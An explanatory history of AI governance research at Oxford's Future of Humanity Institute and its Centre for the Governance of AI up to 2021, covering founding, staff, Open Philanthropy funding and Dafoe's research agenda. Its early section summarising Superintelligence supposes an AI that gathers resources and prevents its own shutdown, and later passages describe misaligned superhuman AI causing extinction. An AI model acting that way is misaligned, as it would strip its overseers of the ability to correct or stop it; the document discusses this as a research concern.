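# AI governance research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before 2021

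## The institute, the program and its people

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Between about 2015 and 2020, a small group there worked on what its members came to call AI governance. The term covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, as well as the study of them. From 2018 the group was called the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, and GovAI here also refers to the earlier Oxford program. Its members wrote a research agenda for the new field, models of competition between AI developers, surveys of experts and of the public, studies of China, and proposals for companies and governments. Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called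 Coefficient Giving, provided much of the money.

### From human enhancement to superintelligence

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started with a grant from the donor James Martin for an initial three years. On its first web page, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". In the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement (drugs, genetic selection and other ways of raising human abilities), partly because the European Union would pay for it. These details come from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving member of staff who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

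FHI's early interest in existential risk outlasted its enhancement work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Bostrom had argued in 2003, before FHI existed, that reducing such risks deserves extraordinary priority. If humanity survives and spreads beyond Earth, the future could contain a vast number of good lives. On a moral view that adds up the value of all those lives, every year of delay in getting there is a great waste, but extinction would be far worse because it would lose the whole sum. Someone who holds this view should therefore care far more about making the long future safe than about bringing it forward. But someone who thinks that people who may never exist have no claim on the living can reject this conclusion without disputing any of the facts.

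Longtermism is the later name for the wider view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The movement's ideas owe much to two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who worked at FHI. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, and FHI's researchers learned from them to pick topics where their own work would make the most difference. The connection also explains the governance research's focus on extreme risks. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led GovAI, wrote its research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). In the preface, he explained that he concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He added that this did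 not necessarily mean such dangers were probable.

AI came to dominate FHI's work more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, FHI hired two technical researchers over the next two years, and the book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The Oxford group used "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks. Bostrom's main concern was how anyone could control such a system, and two claims made the problem look hard. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might have no goals its makers would approve of. The second is that many different goals would give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources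 and preventing its own shutdown.

The book reached a very large audience for a work of academic philosophy. *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to a national assessment of British research, reports sales of more than 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages. Bill Gates and Elon Musk endorsed the book. FHI's income rose substantially afterwards.

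### From safe AI to the people who build it

AI safety is the technical study of how to build systems that behave as intended, and FHI's researchers published on it at the main computer science conferences. They also came to think that a technical solution might not be enough. A method for building safe AI helps only if the people who build the most powerful systems have it, have time to apply it, and want to. A company that fears losing to a rival may skip the safety work. A government could use a perfectly obedient system to make its own rule permanent, without any engineering error. FHI's interests in safety and governance overlapped, although Sandberg presents governance as the next stage. FHI issued a model of racing between AI developers as a technical report in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* came out.

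In 2018, Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which deals with how AI is built, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. AI governance aims to make it more likely that those people have the goals, incentives, time, training and organizational support to act for the benefit of humanity. He defined the governance problem as designing the worldwide norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure that people build and use advanced AI for good. Because this definition describes an aim, it doesn't easily cover bad laws or reckless industry customs. In a later handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) used the term for the norms and institutions that actually shape AI, good or bad, and for the policy and research efforts to make it go well.

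According to Dafoe, the field was preparing for transformative AI, which he defined as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Open Philanthropy used the same term only for AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Dafoe knew of this stricter definition but recommended the looser one, while admitting that it might draw attention away from the most important effects. He thought the looser definition let researchers join the broader conversation about AI, most of which isn't about revolutionary change, and kept them alert to changes that start small. Few people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would have called them revolutionary. The difference matters when comparing forecasts, because a system could meet Dafoe's definition and fall far short of Open Philanthropy's.

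### The strategic research center of 2015

Funding for policy work on long-term AI became available in 2015. Nearly 300 applicants sought grants from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which was distributing money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. On 1 July, the University of Oxford (2015) announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* that the round's largest award would go jointly to FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a sister institute at Cambridge. Kumar (2016) gives the sum as $1.5 million in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*.

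The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the published summary of the proposal, describes a center that would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact. The center would deal only with the longer term, when AI systems come to exceed human abilities in most domains that matter. The applicants argued that with nuclear fission and similar technologies, policy had often come after the technology, and catastrophic risks had followed. Because safety strategies might take decades to put in place, they thought the work had to begin before anyone could build general-purpose AI that broadly surpassed humans. They feared irresponsible governments and other "bad actors" as well as the technology itself. They called the center a "step change in technology policy" because its staff would formulate, analyze and even test regulation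 for technology that did not yet exist.

That was a lot to promise for $1.5 million. Kumar lists three publications from the center's first year, none of them a draft policy: a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should work in the open, a draft by Ord on the making of the atomic bomb, and a computer science paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The center also held workshops on AI control and responsible development, and added some staff. Three years after the award, Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, conceded in the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) that the group still lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", which she attributed to the uncertainty of the whole problem. The same article describes GovAI as the main research program to have evolved from the center. The center fell short of its proposal on policy,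 and its more lasting contribution was probably to give a few people time to work out what the questions were.

### Dafoe's move from Yale, and three founding dates

Dafoe had studied war and peace between great powers at Yale University. He had followed AI since he was an undergraduate and meant to work on it once he had tenure. He would reassure friends that there was still time, because machines could not yet beat people at the board game Go. Then in 2016 the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that could. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that he realized he could not wait and contacted Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute announced in its review of 2016 that it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top American university to strengthen its focus on what it then called "AI strategy".

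Dafoe estimated that the study of AI governance was about two years behind AI safety. AI researchers, who worked closely with the technology, were the first to see a safety problem. Social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology and noticed later.

Different sources put GovAI's beginning in 2016, 2017 or 2018. The reason is that Dafoe moved to Oxford by degrees and the group changed its name on the way:

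- In 2016 Dafoe, still at Yale, and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group. By the end of that year the Future of Humanity Institute counted eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.
- In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Yale, recorded in Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, that let Dafoe do part of his research in Oxford over the following year. A Future of Humanity Institute update from 2017 has him on sabbatical from Yale and organizing FHI's strategy team with Flynn.
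- In the last quarter of 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute launched the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors.
- In 2018 the program became the Center for the Governance of AI (the British spelling came later). The change of name, according to GovAI's annual report for that year, was a way of signalling growth, both past and planned. Dafoe's formal employment at Oxford dates only from 4 September 2018, by the University of Oxford's record.

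Writers date GovAI's founding to 2016 if they count the Yale group, or to 2017 if they count from the Oxford program. GovAI itself gives 2018 and treats the two earlier groups as predecessors. The dates matter little for the research, since much the same people worked on much the same questions throughout.

### The staff

GovAI was never large. According to its annual reports, it had five full-time researchers in 2018, a core team of seven researchers with 16 affiliates and collaborators in 2019, and a core team of nine with 21 in 2020. Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people in the May 2018 interview, presumably because he included some who were not full-time researchers. FHI as a whole had grown to around 24 people by the end of 2016 and reached about 40 just before the pandemic. GovAI eventually became its largest team. Over 250 people applied for GovAI's first summer fellowship in 2019,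 and five got places.

Flynn came to FHI with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. According to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, he was GovAI's founding assistant director. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher hired for the 2015 center, was at FHI from July 2016 to August 2018. He led the writing of a widely reported study of how criminals and states might misuse AI, while also writing a doctoral dissertation for Arizona State University. Ben Garfinkel, who now directs GovAI, worked on the balance between attackers and defenders and later became known for questioning the classic arguments that AI is dangerous.

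Leung wrote her doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as those technologies matured. She also managed projects, as did Markus Anderljung, who later headed operations and policy engagement. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI strategy and published a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. Baobao Zhang ran opinion surveys. Cullen O'Keefe used his legal training to study how AI companies might bind themselves to share very large profits. Toby Shevlane, who joined in 2019, studied when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it.

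Several of these people held posts elsewhere while they worked with GovAI, or kept an affiliation after they left, so its lists of publications include work done partly outside GovAI. The GovAI report for 2020, for example, includes a long paper on how outsiders could verify what AI developers claim about their systems. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI led that project, and of the paper's 59 authors, three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates. The list is therefore a better guide to the network's interests than to the output of the nine people in Oxford.

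In June 2021 GovAI left Oxford to become an independent non-profit. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

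## Open Philanthropy's grants and what they paid for

Until 2015 FHI got most of its money from the Oxford Martin School, the university body through which James Martin had made his founding gift. According to Sandberg's breakdown, the school supplied about 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, while the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each. The breakdown seems to leave out research grants. Open Philanthropy first paid for governance work indirectly, by contributing to the grant round that funded the 2015 center. It began funding FHI directly in 2016 and soon became the institute's most important donor. Open Philanthropy made grants together with its partner foundation, Good Ventures, so the same grant often appears under both names.

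The grants up to the end of 2020 that concern FHI, GovAI or Dafoe were:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FHI and its Cambridge sister institute, through the Future of Life Institute | Part of a $1.5 million award | The strategic research center |
| 2016 | FHI | $115,652 | Hiring a biosecurity researcher, Piers Millett |
| March 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | General support |
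| July 2017 | Yale University | $299,320 | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI |
| 2018 | University of Oxford | $429,770 | The same research, now at Oxford |
| July 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 committed, out of up to £13,428,434 | Work on AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
| February 2020 | FHI | $939,263 | Doctoral positions |
| May 2020 | FHI | $1,586,224 | Places for early-career researchers |
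| 2020 | University of Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism | $776,271 | An office that FHI would share |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Visiting researchers |

### The case for FHI in 2017

In 2017 FHI was earning and spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that were hard to predict. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to put £1 million of the new grant into its reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With more than a year's income in reserve, it could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants.

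Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output. He also found FHI's researchers broad and philosophically sophisticated, and saw it as a strength that they shared the values of effective altruism. FHI was already working with DeepMind on technical safety. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions.

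Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. Much of FHI's most important work seemed to come from Bostrom, who already had funding and gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, so extra money might bring diminishing returns. The funder thought junior staff might choose better projects, or carry them out better, with senior supervision. FHI also had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy, and its limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology could weaken its credibility or cause it to miss important points.

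These doubts are hard to reconcile with the case for the grant. If Bostrom already had funding, a bigger reserve and some junior hires were not an obvious way to help him produce more work. The grant makes more sense as insurance for an institute that had no close substitute.

Dafoe's arrival addressed some of the doubts, whether or not Open Philanthropy intended it to. Open Philanthropy said its July 2017 grant to Yale covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and the salary, relocation and health insurance Dafoe needed for the work in Oxford. This gave FHI a senior political scientist with junior staff to direct. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a further £323,646 for the same research, this time to the University of Oxford.

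### The 2018 award and the hiring freeze

The July 2018 award was many times larger. It offered up to £13,428,434 over three years, or almost £4.5 million a year, when the institute had recently been spending about £1 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists three main uses: a training program under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research, and GovAI. The training program, which FHI called the Research Scholars Programme, gave young researchers two years at the institute to find their own topics. FHI said the money would also pay for up to eight graduate students.

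Oxford announced the grant as £13.3 million because its maximum was then £13,328,434, the figure Good Ventures reported. Open Philanthropy later raised the maximum by £100,000. The grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The donors committed £6 million immediately and made the rest depend on FHI's hiring.

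Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant stayed unspent because the faculty, which handled FHI's hiring, had limited administrative capacity and later imposed freezes. He gives no figure. By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last updated the award, it had committed $12,250,810, or roughly £9.2 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of its other Oxford grants from 2018 and 2020. FHI had evidently hired enough people to release some of the conditional money, but about £3.4 million to £4.2 million of the ceiling remained uncommitted. Some of the committed money may also have gone unspent.

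An FHI administrator invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails read and written to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg tells this story from the institute's side, although he concedes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics. The fundraising freeze that began in 2020 was not complete, since in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,121,861, through the university, for FHI's early-career researchers.

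Open Philanthropy sent GovAI's own grant of $450,000 by a different route, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that supports university researchers. The grant was to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Good Ventures dates it to May 2020 in *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*. Open Philanthropy offered no new argument for the grant and saw the pros and cons much as before. Its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by pooling the members' judgments. Sending the money through a charity would have spared GovAI some of the university's paperwork, though Open Philanthropy did not give this as a reason. Open Philanthropy reported that a later grant to GovAI, of $2,537,600 over two years, went through the Centre for Effective Altruism.

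### Sign uncertainty

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy explained the thinking behind its AI governance grants in late 2020, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The funder wanted to improve the odds that transformative AI, strictly defined as AI as momentous as the Industrial Revolution, would turn out well. To do that it needed intermediate goals, such as a particular law or a change in the pace of research. For many of these it could not tell whether success would help or harm, a problem Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

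A numerical example in the same post shows why this matters to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. A second grant of the same size has the same chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. It is twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value is only 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, at $50,000 each. Open Philanthropy practiced what it called "hits-based giving", in which a few large successes make up for many failures. That approach can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but a grant that does harm reduces the gains from the successes.

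On this view, research looked attractive because it might show whether pursuing a goal would do good or harm before anyone spent money on it, and training looked attractive because capable people could act later, when they knew more. Muehlhauser gave GovAI as an example of both kinds of grant. Open Philanthropy also supported advocacy for goals it already believed in, such as better methods for making sure advanced AI systems work as intended, and it paid for advice to governments through think tanks in Washington. But because it had few goals it was confident enough to push, much of the money went to people still working out the questions.

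The argument assumes that it is easier to tell whether research and training will help or harm than whether advocacy will. That is open to doubt, because people who train in AI governance go on to advise ministers or work for AI companies, where they push for particular policies, and a funder cannot know in advance whether those policies will help. Delay also has a downside, since governments and companies will make decisions whether or not the research is ready. By late 2020 Open Philanthropy had been paying for Dafoe's research for more than three years, and it still had no concrete list of goals that it thought worth pursuing. Muehlhauser explained that the funder's expectations about the effects of such goals were still changing a great deal as it learned more.

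Muehlhauser's own model of success was a 1991 task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union, funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. Ash Carter, one of the researchers, briefed the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed after the meeting to help their staff draft a bill. The resulting program had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The research mattered because Carter went straight from it to drafting legislation, with a definite proposal that senators were ready to take up. GovAI had money for research, but in 2018 its own staff admitted that they lacked concrete proposals for the near term.

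Uncertainty about whether the work would do good or harm also explains the later grants better than the first one. Open Philanthropy based its 2017 case for funding FHI on the quality of FHI's people and the lack of alternatives, and most of the money went into a reserve.

### How much went to AI governance

The large grants to FHI also paid for biosecurity, technical AI safety and philosophy, so governance research received far less than the full amounts. In a table attached to the 2020 post, Open Philanthropy estimated how much of each grant had supported AI governance, using three bands: under 35%, 35% to 90%, and over 90%. It put the grants for Dafoe and GovAI in the top band and the general grants to FHI in the bottom one.

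Two of the 2020 entries have only short labels. "FHI at Oxford University, renewal" is probably the May 2020 grant in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, because the table appears to be in reverse chronological order and this entry is next to GovAI's grant from the same month. The other candidate is the February grant in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. "Oxford University" is most likely the $776,271 grant for a new office, since the neighboring awards on Open Philanthropy's list of grants to the university are for subjects such as animal welfare and genetic engineering, which have little to do with AI governance.

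If those matches are right, the most that AI governance can have received is as follows:

- The Dafoe and GovAI grants, counted in full: $299,320 + $429,770 + $450,000 = $1,179,090.
- The FHI grants of 2017 and 2018, at 35%: 0.35 × ($1,995,425 + $12,250,810) = $4,986,182.
- The two 2020 entries, at 35%: 0.35 × ($1,586,224 + $776,271) = $826,873.

The sum is $6,992,145, or about $7 million out of $17.8 million. The ceiling would be about $6.8 million if the renewal was the doctoral grant, or about $7.3 million if the entry covers both grants. The sum excludes the 2015 center. Adding all of its $1.5 million would raise the ceiling to roughly $8.5 million, although some of that money came from Musk and some went to Cambridge.

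The true figure could be much lower. If almost none of the money in the bottom band went to AI governance, the total would be only 90% of the first line, about $1.06 million. That is about $265,000 a year over four years, which would not have paid for GovAI's core team of seven to nine people. The real amount was probably well above this minimum, since Open Philanthropy also named GovAI as one of the main uses of the 2018 award. Open Philanthropy described its percentages as "just guesses", and they apply to the money it awarded, not the money FHI spent. FHI left an unknown part of the awards unspent.

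### What Open Philanthropy can take credit for

FHI and GovAI had funders besides Open Philanthropy. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. The Leverhulme Trust was another funder, and FHI took part in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund supported work at GovAI. By July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given FHI nearly $250,000, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page.

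Of these funders, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably mattered most for governance research. By Sandberg's count, FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in FLI's 2015 grant round. FLI also awarded $276,000 for a "Governance of AI Programme" while Dafoe was still at Yale. According to FLI's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), that grant covered Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements on AI, and features of the technology that might shape states' strategies. Much of what GovAI went on to publish falls under those headings, so not all of it can be credited to Open Philanthropy. However, the two funders were not fully separate, since Open Philanthropy made grants to FLI every year from 2015 to 2018.

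Open Philanthropy also deserves only part of the credit because FHI's racing model and *Superintelligence* came before any of its money, and Dafoe's first research group began before the Yale gifts. The grants more plausibly explain how quickly the work grew afterwards and how large it became. They paid for Dafoe's move and assistants, and let GovAI plan several years ahead. Without the grants, GovAI would probably still have existed in some form, but it would have been smaller and might have spent more of its time on whatever academic funders wanted to support, as FHI had in its early years.

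Open Philanthropy was close to the people it funded. Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants to FHI, co-wrote a policy report with Bostrom, according to Sandberg's history. FHI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's public account of the 2017 grant before it was published. One aim of that grant was to strengthen the effective altruism community. Good Ventures noted that the office grant put FHI in the same building as the Centre for Effective Altruism and two other organizations. Open Philanthropy also made a grant in 2017 to OpenAI, one of the companies whose conduct GovAI studied.

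Nothing in this record suggests that the funder altered a finding. General support leaves researchers freer than a grant for a fixed project does, and Sandberg says that FHI could expand in whatever ways its staff thought would make the most difference. He also describes the foundation as aligned with FHI's mission. The foundation more likely influenced which groups got funded. Because shared values counted in an applicant's favor, a group that thought extreme risks from AI were negligible would have found it harder to win the same support. Critics of effective altruist money have objected to its influence on the field.

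The closeness also affects how much weight to give the funder's praise. Muehlhauser listed work he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, including O'Keefe's research with GovAI colleagues and the long paper on verifying developers' claims. He said he chose the examples regardless of who funded them, and he presumed each had helped only very slightly.

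## The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe finished a first draft of his research agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. The 53-page document lists questions and references for people thinking of joining a field that barely existed. Dafoe warned that it might feel like a "firehose" and suggested that readers skim most of it. He declined to rank the questions because he thought the field needed a wide range of work and people should choose questions that suited their skills and interests. Three shorter pieces by Dafoe and his colleagues completed the framework, covering what good policy would look like, how AI can do harm without anyone intending it, and how research might help.

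### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe compared the field to planning a new city. Planners need technical facts, such as the price and strength of steel. They also have to deal with developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can end up harming one another. And they need some idea of what a good city would be like. Dafoe called the corresponding parts of AI governance the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. Typical questions, in paraphrase, are:

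- **Technical landscape.** Will AI gain many powerful abilities at about the same time, or one by one? How much time and money will safety require late in development? Could outsiders tell whether a system is safe?
- **AI politics.** Will AI make totalitarian governments more capable and harder to overthrow? When would a state take control of AI research or make it secret? What could shock the public as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957?
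- **Ideal governance.** What values could different groups agree on? Which institutions could prevent new extreme risks without turning into tyrannies?

Dafoe started with whether progress could be sudden because the answer affects much of the rest of the agenda. If most of the important abilities arrive together, there is little point in studying their order. This could happen when a bottleneck is removed. Suppose progress equals the smallest of three inputs, min(X, Y, Z), such as computing power, data and algorithms. If X = 0 and the other two equal 1, progress is 0. Raising X to 1 takes progress straight to 1. Progress might also be sudden if a single ability unlocked many tasks, or if AI sped up AI research. However, Dafoe noted that technology has usually advanced gradually, unevenly and in many places at once.

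In the part on politics, Dafoe gave most weight to international security. He listed six conditions that make agreements between states more likely, and judged that AI met four of them less well than other domains. Rivals would struggle to agree on what counted as compliance and to check it, a state that cheated could gain a great deal, and the other side could lose badly.

Dafoe admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part. In the abstract of an earlier talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, this part was called "AI governance", the name he later gave the whole field. He had a practical reason for starting on it early. While nobody knows who will get rich from AI, companies and countries might commit to sharing wealth that they would refuse to share later.

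### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to end. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to carry out repression, but autonomous weapons could replace them. AI could also cause war between great powers by making a first strike more tempting or by speeding up a crisis until people could no longer manage it. AI systems with broadly superhuman abilities might not share human values, which could lead to extinction. Finally, even if the world avoided these disasters, competition could destroy much of what people care about by repeatedly forcing everyone to choose between their values and keeping up with their rivals.

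Dafoe saw all four as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible. Companies and states therefore have too little reason to be careful, and the harms would cross borders and generations. He concluded that the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, were plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. They could greatly reduce the dangers and perhaps eliminate them. Without such institutions, it might take a "technical miracle" to come through safely.

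The argument applies to a company that rushes out an unsafe system. The company keeps the profit while everyone shares the danger, so it will take more risk than the public would choose. Competition does not always have this effect, since car makers can win customers by selling safer cars. The problem arises when the people at risk are not the buyers. Dafoe later added that a close contest can push rivals to take too much risk even when they endanger only themselves.

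The argument is weaker for totalitarianism. A dictator's harm to others is an externality by Dafoe's definition, but the dictator may control the institutions that should prevent it. The word "sufficient" is also justified only if people can either make superhuman AI safe or hold off building it for as long as it would be unsafe. An institution that could enforce a long delay would need great power, which Dafoe also worried about.

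### Safety, governance and what the agenda left out

Dafoe divided all the work needed to build beneficial AI into two categories that don't overlap, AI safety and AI governance. But the difficulty of safety determines how hard governance will be. He called safety easy if preventing catastrophe would cost about 1% to 10% as much as developing the system, and medium if it would cost 10% to 100%. Above 100% it would be hard or nearly impossible, like a moon landing without a test launch. Companies may need only modest pressure to provide safety if it is cheap, but governments may have to take far more drastic steps if it is expensive and even a small lead is very valuable.

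Even a safety problem of medium difficulty could go badly. Accidents that people survive can lead to lawsuits, regulation and better practice, as they have in other industries. Dafoe worried that there might be no such accidents before an irreversible one, or that safety might require two years of work on a finished system that its owner was impatient to use.

Dafoe focused on extreme risks partly because of his readers' interests. He gave three other reasons: such risks often need early attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people dislike losses more than they value gains. As a result, the agenda contains very little on discrimination by existing systems, or on their use in hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. Dafoe mentioned that Google's photo software had labeled Black people as gorillas, but as an example of a local fix that would not generalize, since Google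 had simply removed the label. He treated near-term security problems largely as smaller versions of later ones.

### Policy for a world with superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to develop the agenda's part on ideal governance. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016) was their first version of the paper. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what properties policy should then have. To avoid choosing between political ideologies, they looked for changes that people of many ideologies would want.

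They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for an arrow attached to every point in a space. Each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way someone in that position should move. Someone who now gives economic equality an importance of X should give it f_Y(X) under the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount to X, so an egalitarian and a libertarian would both give equality more weight but still disagree.

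The result was a list of desiderata, or desirable properties, under four headings:

| Heading | Desirable properties |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress; safe AI; drastic stabilizing measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow; little turbulence |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a little generosity; reasonable continuity in wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated choices about creating new beings |
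| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; rules that can adapt |

The case for sharing AI's benefits starts with fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to its risks, so she should also get part of the gain. The case for "at least a little generosity" rests on a calculation. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level depending on the measure used, or about six doublings. In a world that rich, whether the wealthy gave anything at all would matter much more than whether they gave 1% or 10%.

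The population heading covers problems that only digital minds would create. If such minds could vote and copy themselves, they could quickly outnumber human voters. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people in effect buy votes by paying for copies.

The method gives directions but no weights, so it cannot settle conflicts between items on the list. Speed may conflict with safety, and a power strong enough to stabilize the world could also oppress it. Not everyone will agree on the directions, either. Someone who fears tyranny more than chaos could accept every assumption about superintelligence and still want less capacity for fast global decisions. A reader made a more basic complaint in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, that it was unclear how much of the full list the paper was supposed to cover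 or why anyone needed the list so early. Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to later research.

### Structural risk

In 2018 people usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out structural risk, which is harm that arises because AI changes the incentives people and states face, even without an accident or ill will. Dafoe's agenda had already touched on the idea under the name "systemic risks".

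Their historical example was the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but still disputed account, this helped to start and widen the First World War, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden submarines and missiles, a state that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

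Zwetsloot and Dafoe also used the idea to explain an apparent accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

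The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. The idea of structural causes is therefore more useful as a prompt to look further back for causes than as a third category of disaster. It is also a reason for historians and social scientists to join the engineers working on the problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them involved because many of them study how bad outcomes come about that nobody wanted.

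### Expertise in place of a plan

In September 2020 Dafoe published a fuller account of the research's purpose, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He distinguished three ways of thinking about advanced AI: as one or a few superintelligent agents, as a varied "ecology" of many systems, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity. If a superintelligent agent is likely to appear soon, the priority is to help the few groups that might build it. On the other two views, the danger arises in many more situations, and governance needs people who understand trade, war, law and public opinion. Dafoe thought uncertainty about which view was right justified investing in all three.

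He also doubted that anyone could solve the main problems in advance. He wrote that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, made many years ahead, was "almost guaranteed to fail", and he drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the attempt to establish that control in 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have predicted, including bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage and the personalities of a few officials. It would have helped to have a range of experts who could adapt to events and whom the decision-makers trusted.

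Dafoe estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its answers, such as better-trained researchers, contacts and credibility. He still advised most people to concentrate on good research, because that was how they would gain these benefits. GovAI listed two major reports and 15 academic publications for 2020.

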